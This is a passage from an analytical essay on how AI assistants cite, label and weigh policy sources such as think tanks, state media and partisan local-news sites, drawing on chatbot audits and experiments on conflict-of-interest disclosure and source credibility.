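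All this research covers news sites, and nobody seems to have done the same count for think tanks. But think tanks usually publish for free because they want to be read, and Quorum and Soapbox advise their clients to allow AI crawlers. An assistant could easily find a trade association's job-loss estimate and miss the newspaper investigation that discredited it. That weakens checking, which relies on published criticism, and also balancing, if the assistant can access only one side's work. In the invented example, an assistant that could read only B would have a typical error of 30.4, even after correcting B's slant perfectly. The policy of relying on official estimates is least affected, because CBO and the US statistical agencies put their figures online for free.

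### Two tests with foreign propaganda

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in October and November 2025 and found that 57 percent of their responses cited state-aligned media (Siskind 2026, *AI-Amplified Narratives*). It asked roughly 180 questions about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions over Taiwan, some neutral and some worded to favor one side, and ended each with "Cite your sources." FDD argues that assistants cite foreign state media so often because outlets such as Al Jazeera, which the Qatari government mainly funds, are free to read and open to crawlers, while leading Western newspapers are not. This explanation is plausible, but the test didn't directly compare open and closed sources.

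FDD is an advocacy organization that campaigns for a tougher policy toward several of the governments whose media it counted, and it wants AI companies to rank those outlets lower. Its regional experts decided which outlets were state-aligned. The result depends heavily on one of those decisions, because Al Jazeera alone came up for 52 percent of the questions. FDD classes Al Jazeera as propaganda and the BBC as independent, and a reader who put Al Jazeera in between would get a much lower total. FDD also acknowledges that the sample was small and that the models were updated during the test.

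An assistant can cite a source without adopting its view. Siskind says that the answers were often more balanced than the pages they cited, and treats this as a danger for users who click through. In one example, ChatGPT said that Israel controlled more than 50 percent of Gaza and linked to pages with figures of 70 and 81 percent. Siskind calls this a serious factual divergence, but at least part of the difference comes from definitions. The 70 percent figure referred to no-go zones, and the 81 percent figure included areas under displacement orders.

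The memo's finding that the models were poor at spotting state media is more useful for discounting, because an assistant can't apply FDD's proposed discount to outlets it doesn't recognize as state media. When FDD gave Claude the list of cited outlets, Claude missed Press TV, which the Iranian state owns, and added a Cuban agency that wasn't on the list.

The assistants did better in a later test. In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on propaganda claims to six chatbots and four search engines in the summer of 2026. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources, so it had no obvious reason to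 want the chatbots to do this well.

The two results are compatible, since FDD counted sources and NPR looked at whether the answers resisted a falsehood. An assistant can cite Al Jazeera and still reject a false premise. NPR's newer test is more relevant to users who read only the answer. But reporters had already corrected the false claim about who shelled a monastery. A slanted estimate of job losses is harder to catch, because there may be no published correction for the assistant to find.

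## What an assistant should tell the user about its sources

An assistant can weigh its sources well and still leave the user unable to judge the result, because the user sees only the answer. The answer could disclose five things about a figure:

1. who produced it;
2. what that organization wants;
3. who funds the organization;
4. what its rivals say, and why their figures differ;
5. how the assistant weighed or checked the figure.

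An assistant that cites the claim that a $25 minimum wage would eliminate 5.01 million jobs should name the Employment Policies Institute as the source and say that it usually argues against minimum wage increases. The assistant should also mention any money the institute receives from restaurant owners. It should explain that the labor-aligned Economic Policy Institute proposes a slower increase and gives no job-loss figure. Finally, it should say whether it has tested the estimate's assumption about how many jobs each increase eliminates.

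An assistant should name the organization so the user can find the report, and describe its aims and funding, which may indicate the direction of any slant. It should also give rivals' reasons for disagreeing, so the user can see what the dispute is about. Finally, it should explain how it weighed the source, which is easy to leave out but necessary for the user to understand a discounted figure. If an assistant reduces an institute's estimate of 5 million lost jobs to 1.8 million, as in the earlier example, a user who searches for the new number won't find it published anywhere.

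### What assistants disclose now

In September 2026, NewsGuard analysts published an audit in Politico Magazine of how seven chatbots answered election questions. The questions involved 12 partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Novaknown reports that 81 of the 168 answers (48.2 percent) cited at least one such site. A chatbot called a cited site partisan in only one answer. In 7.7 percent of answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the text.

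ChatGPT cited the sites in 71 percent of its answers and Grok in 29 percent. That gap is probably real, but with only 24 answers per chatbot, the order of the five in between could be due to chance. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often.

NewsGuard has two products that benefit from this result. NewsGuard (2026) announced that its $4.95-a-month browser extension now shows its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and its own chatbot draws only on sources it has vetted. Because the analysts built their questions around the 12 sites, 48.2 percent is probably well above the rate for ordinary election questions. The choice of questions can raise the number of citations, but it hardly explains why the chatbots labeled only one answer.

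NPR's investigation of sites promoting Democrats found something similar with different questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those NPR collected. Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so an assistant can avoid promoting them. ChatGPT couldn't have named the owner, who is unknown, but it could have warned users that the Kalamazoo Beacon doesn't disclose its owner and covers a single candidate.

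Readers often learn very little from a site's name. The Alaska Independent belongs to a group named American Independent Media and has no connection with the Juneau Independent, the newspaper that reported on it. Seeing the site may not help much either. In a study of partisan local-news sites described in the Columbia Journalism Review, more than a third of participants formed a good first impression, usually from superficial features such as a clean design. Most had a negative impression by the end, but often because they came back and found that nobody had updated the homepage, which someone who reads only an assistant's answer won't notice.

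State media raise a similar problem. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that, in one test, four chatbots cited state-controlled outlets in 35 percent of their answers about foreign policy. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that AI answers mostly cite such outlets about as often as search engines link to them. But search results usually show the site next to each link, while an assistant may blend several sources into one paragraph.

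### Links without names

Assistants link to sources more often than they name them. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) questioned four companies' cheaper models on 140 recent articles from Canadian news outlets, with web search turned on. By default, 52 percent of the answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28 percent named any Canadian source in the text. The models named the outlet that published the article in 1 to 16 percent of answers.

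| Model | Linked to a Canadian news site by default | Named the outlet when the question named it and asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 95% |
| Claude | 66% | 97% |
| Grok | 45% | 74% |
| ChatGPT | 29% | 86% |

Bridgman and Owen may well be right that models can name their sources and that companies choose not to make this the default, but they base this on the last column, which is weak evidence. A user who asks what the Toronto Star reported has already supplied the name, so the model only has to repeat it. A question that asks for sources without naming any is a fairer test. The audit included such questions, but its headline rates don't come from them. Bridgman and Owen, who are at McGill University, want regulators to consider what AI companies take from news publishers, so they have a reason to emphasize the gap.

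With web search off, the models gave no source in 92 percent of the answers that showed some knowledge of a news event. A policy figure that a model recalls from training may well come without a source too.

An assistant can also name the wrong source. In a spot check, Claude's consumer app used facts from the Toronto Star's reporting on a canceled condo project but credited Toronto Life, a free magazine that had repeated them. An assistant could easily make the same mistake with policy research, crediting a think tank for an estimate that university economists produced, or the reverse.

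### What a source label does to readers

Citations can increase readers' trust in an answer even when they are irrelevant to it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some of the citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted the answers more with citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but this doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check.

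An organization's name can greatly affect how credible professional readers find policy research. The political scientist Carey Doberstein gave civil servants in British Columbia excerpts from studies of the minimum wage and of income splitting, a tax policy for couples. For half of them, he switched the authors' names but not the text. In *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, published in Public Health Post, he reports that the odds of a higher credibility rating nearly quadrupled when a report by the right-leaning Fraser Institute seemed to come from University of Toronto academics. The odds fell by 68 percent when a paper by Toronto economists seemed to come from the left-leaning Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives.

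If a reader has a 50 percent chance of giving a text one of the higher ratings, quadrupling the odds raises that chance to 80 percent, and cutting them by 68 percent lowers it to 24 percent. The civil servants therefore seem to have discounted both sides by roughly similar amounts. They trusted advocacy groups even less than think tanks. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) repeated the experiment, and UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016) says analysts in three other provinces gave similar results.

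Some discount was reasonable, since an excerpt can't show what an organization left out. Doberstein thinks that the civil servants were right to consider the source but may have weighed it too heavily, and that they gave academics "a free pass". The experiment can't show whether the discount was too large, because nobody measured the studies' accuracy.

### When disclosure backfires

Telling people about an adviser's interests can leave them worse off. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) demonstrated this with jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value to another participant, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away. The researchers paid the second participant and some advisers for an accurate estimate, and paid other advisers for getting their partner to guess high. In one group, a note in large type under the suggestion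 disclosed that the adviser was paid for a high guess.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Hidden conflict of interest | Disclosed conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Partner's average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Partner's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate more. Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may expect their partners to discount the advice and exaggerate to compensate, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. The partners did discount the advice more, but not enough to make up for the exaggeration.

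With disclosure, the average estimate was very close to the jars' average value of $18.16. This was partly luck, because people tended to undervalue the jars and inflated advice pushed the average toward the truth. Individual estimates became more scattered and less accurate. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment that mostly avoided this problem by using house prices. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who wanted a high guess suggested $236,137 when their incentive was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it.

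An assistant's user is in a somewhat better position than the people who estimated the value of the coins. In that experiment, estimates averaged $3.35 below the advice when the adviser's conflict of interest was hidden and $6.02 below it when the conflict was disclosed. If advisers had kept suggesting $20.16, their average when the conflict was hidden, a $6.02 discount would have brought the average estimate to $14.14, about what people guessed when the adviser was paid for accuracy. This calculation is rough, and the extra discounting wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that much of the harm came from the advisers' reaction to disclosure. An institute can't change the figure it published last year in response to a label an assistant adds today. But if it expects a label or a predictable discount, it could exaggerate its next figure to compensate.

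Readers may also ignore a warning. Cain's dissertation describes a test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a number that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some were told that the person who supplied the number wanted an "artificially high" or artificially low answer. Others saw a vague warning that the person might want to influence them, or a note that the number was random. The numbers strongly affected the students' answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference. Each combination of number and warning had only about 14 students, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result still gives some reason to doubt that adding "according to an advocacy group" will do much to reduce a number's influence on readers who have seen it.

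In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisers could gain a reputation, when their audience could punish them, or when professional norms were strong. Cain and Banker (2020), who review these studies in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments made it unrealistically easy to catch advisers lying. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the point applies to think tanks. When some reasonable methods give job losses and others give job gains, nobody can prove that an institute lied by publishing the figure it liked.

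An assistant can partly supply what was missing in the coin experiment by reporting how an institute's past forecasts turned out, or how unusual its method is, so that the reader learns about the likely error as well as the motive. The institute also has a reputation to lose, and competition may help too. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy say that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers must compete for clients.

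### Objections to labels

Critics worry that an assistant will label only one side. It might write "the conservative Heritage Foundation" but just "the Center for American Progress", or the reverse. Doberstein's results suggest that this could change readers' judgments a great deal without changing the facts. One-sided labeling could also happen by accident. Think tanks often call themselves independent, while their opponents call them partisan. An assistant that copies descriptions from the web may therefore give a harsher label to whichever organization has more critics online.

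An assistant should apply the same rule to every source. If an organization advocates a particular outcome on the question, the assistant should say which one, and it should do the same for a university economist who campaigns for a law. Stating the outcome is better than quoting a rating, because rating companies disagree about the same institutes, while anyone can look up whether an institute opposes a bill. Developers can test for one-sided labeling by asking the same questions with the organizations' positions reversed and counting how often each side gets a label.

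Another objection is that people will read the label and skip the argument, especially if the label is a score. NewsGuard gives the Russian state news agency TASS 15 out of 100, and its extension displays that score inside the chatbot's answer. The score may be enough for a reader deciding whether to trust TASS on Ukraine, but a score is a poor way to decide between two institutes that use the same government data. Still, most people who ask an assistant for a figure weren't going to read a 90-page report, and without a label many of them would accept the figure unquestioned. An assistant can reduce the risk by putting the evidence first and the organization's aims after it.

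Too many disclosures would clutter an answer. If an assistant made five about each of two institutes, the user would have to read ten to get one number. Cain and Banker say that disclosures buried in fine print help only the people who bury them, and users would soon learn to ignore the same warning if it appeared in every answer. An assistant should therefore disclose only what could change the user's conclusion. It can cite the Guttmacher Institute's count of abortions with little more than the institute's name, but it should add a sentence about the institute's position when it cites a Guttmacher estimate of an abortion law's effects. It should mention funding only when the funder has a stake in the question.

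Bridgman and Owen think most people will never ask for citations, so an assistant has to put anything essential in its first answer. It could leave the remaining details for a follow-up question.

Finally, political labels such as "left", "right" and "liberal" mean different things to different readers. An American may take "liberal" to mean left-wing, while an Australian may think of the Liberal Party, which is on the right. Some organizations don't fit either "left" or "right". When a writer for Poynter (2024) asked ChatGPT's search tool "Who should I vote for?", it returned recommendations on Florida ballot measures from Reason, a libertarian magazine.

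An assistant can avoid most ambiguity by stating the organization's position on the specific question. For example, "wants more immigration" means much the same in Canada as in the United States. The assistant still needs to choose its wording carefully, because "supports election integrity" and "supports voting rights" are both slogans. "Favors requiring photo ID to vote" describes a policy in terms that people on both sides would accept.

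### One answer in three versions

Suppose a user asks how many jobs California's $20 fast-food minimum wage eliminated. An assistant could give a bare figure:

> California's $20 fast-food minimum wage eliminated about 18,000 jobs.

It could add labels:

> The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the law eliminated about 18,000 jobs. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, says the evidence shows no job losses.

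Or it could explain the gap:

> Economists disagree about whether the law eliminated any jobs. One group of academic economists estimates that it eliminated about 18,000 of the state's fast-food jobs, or roughly 3 percent. The Cato Institute, which opposes minimum wage laws, has publicized that estimate. Researchers at Berkeley found no loss, and the Economic Policy Institute, which campaigns for higher minimum wages, agrees with them. Much of the disagreement is over which workers to compare with California's fast-food workers, and what would have happened to employment without the law. Another economist ran one analysis 32 different ways and got results ranging from a 2 percent loss to a 2 percent gain. I compared the studies' methods but didn't rerun their numbers.

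The first version is quick to read, but the user can only repeat it and can't tell from it that anyone disagrees. A link at the end would let the user investigate, but Ding's experiment suggests it would also make the claim more convincing to people who never click.

The labeled version shows the dispute and lets the user look up both institutes. But it gives no reason to prefer either figure, so users will probably believe whichever institute they already trust. It also credits Cato with the academic economists' research, and the civil servants in Doberstein's study might have judged the same estimate very differently if it had carried the economists' names.

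The third version lets the user start to evaluate the dispute. A restaurant owner might have an opinion about whether workers in another industry are a fair comparison. A journalist could ask the economists why they chose their method. A careful reader might notice that a 3 percent loss is outside the range of the 32 results, which suggests that the two sides disagree about more than the choices that economist varied. The user also knows that the assistant didn't recompute anything. The user still won't know how many jobs the law eliminated, but can better recognize what kind of new study would settle it.

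The third version is more than 100 words, too long for some users. An assistant could shorten it to two sentences: "Estimates range from no loss to about 18,000 jobs. Economists disagree mainly about which workers to compare." This leaves out both institutes but is still more useful than the labeled version, at least for a user who wants to understand the dispute. If the user planned to quote the figure, the assistant would need to add the names back.

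A researcher could test whether the explanation helps readers by randomly assigning people one of the three versions and asking for their best estimate and a range. The researcher could then show them a new study and see whether they can tell which side it supports. If the explanation works, people on the left and right should give more similar estimates after reading it, and fewer of them should be very confident.

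The main danger of the third version is that the assistant might invent the reason. A false explanation of why two studies differ can sound as sensible as a true one, and it is harder for the user to check than a number. An assistant should therefore explain a gap only when it has found the cause in the studies. Otherwise it should give both figures and say it doesn't know why they differ.
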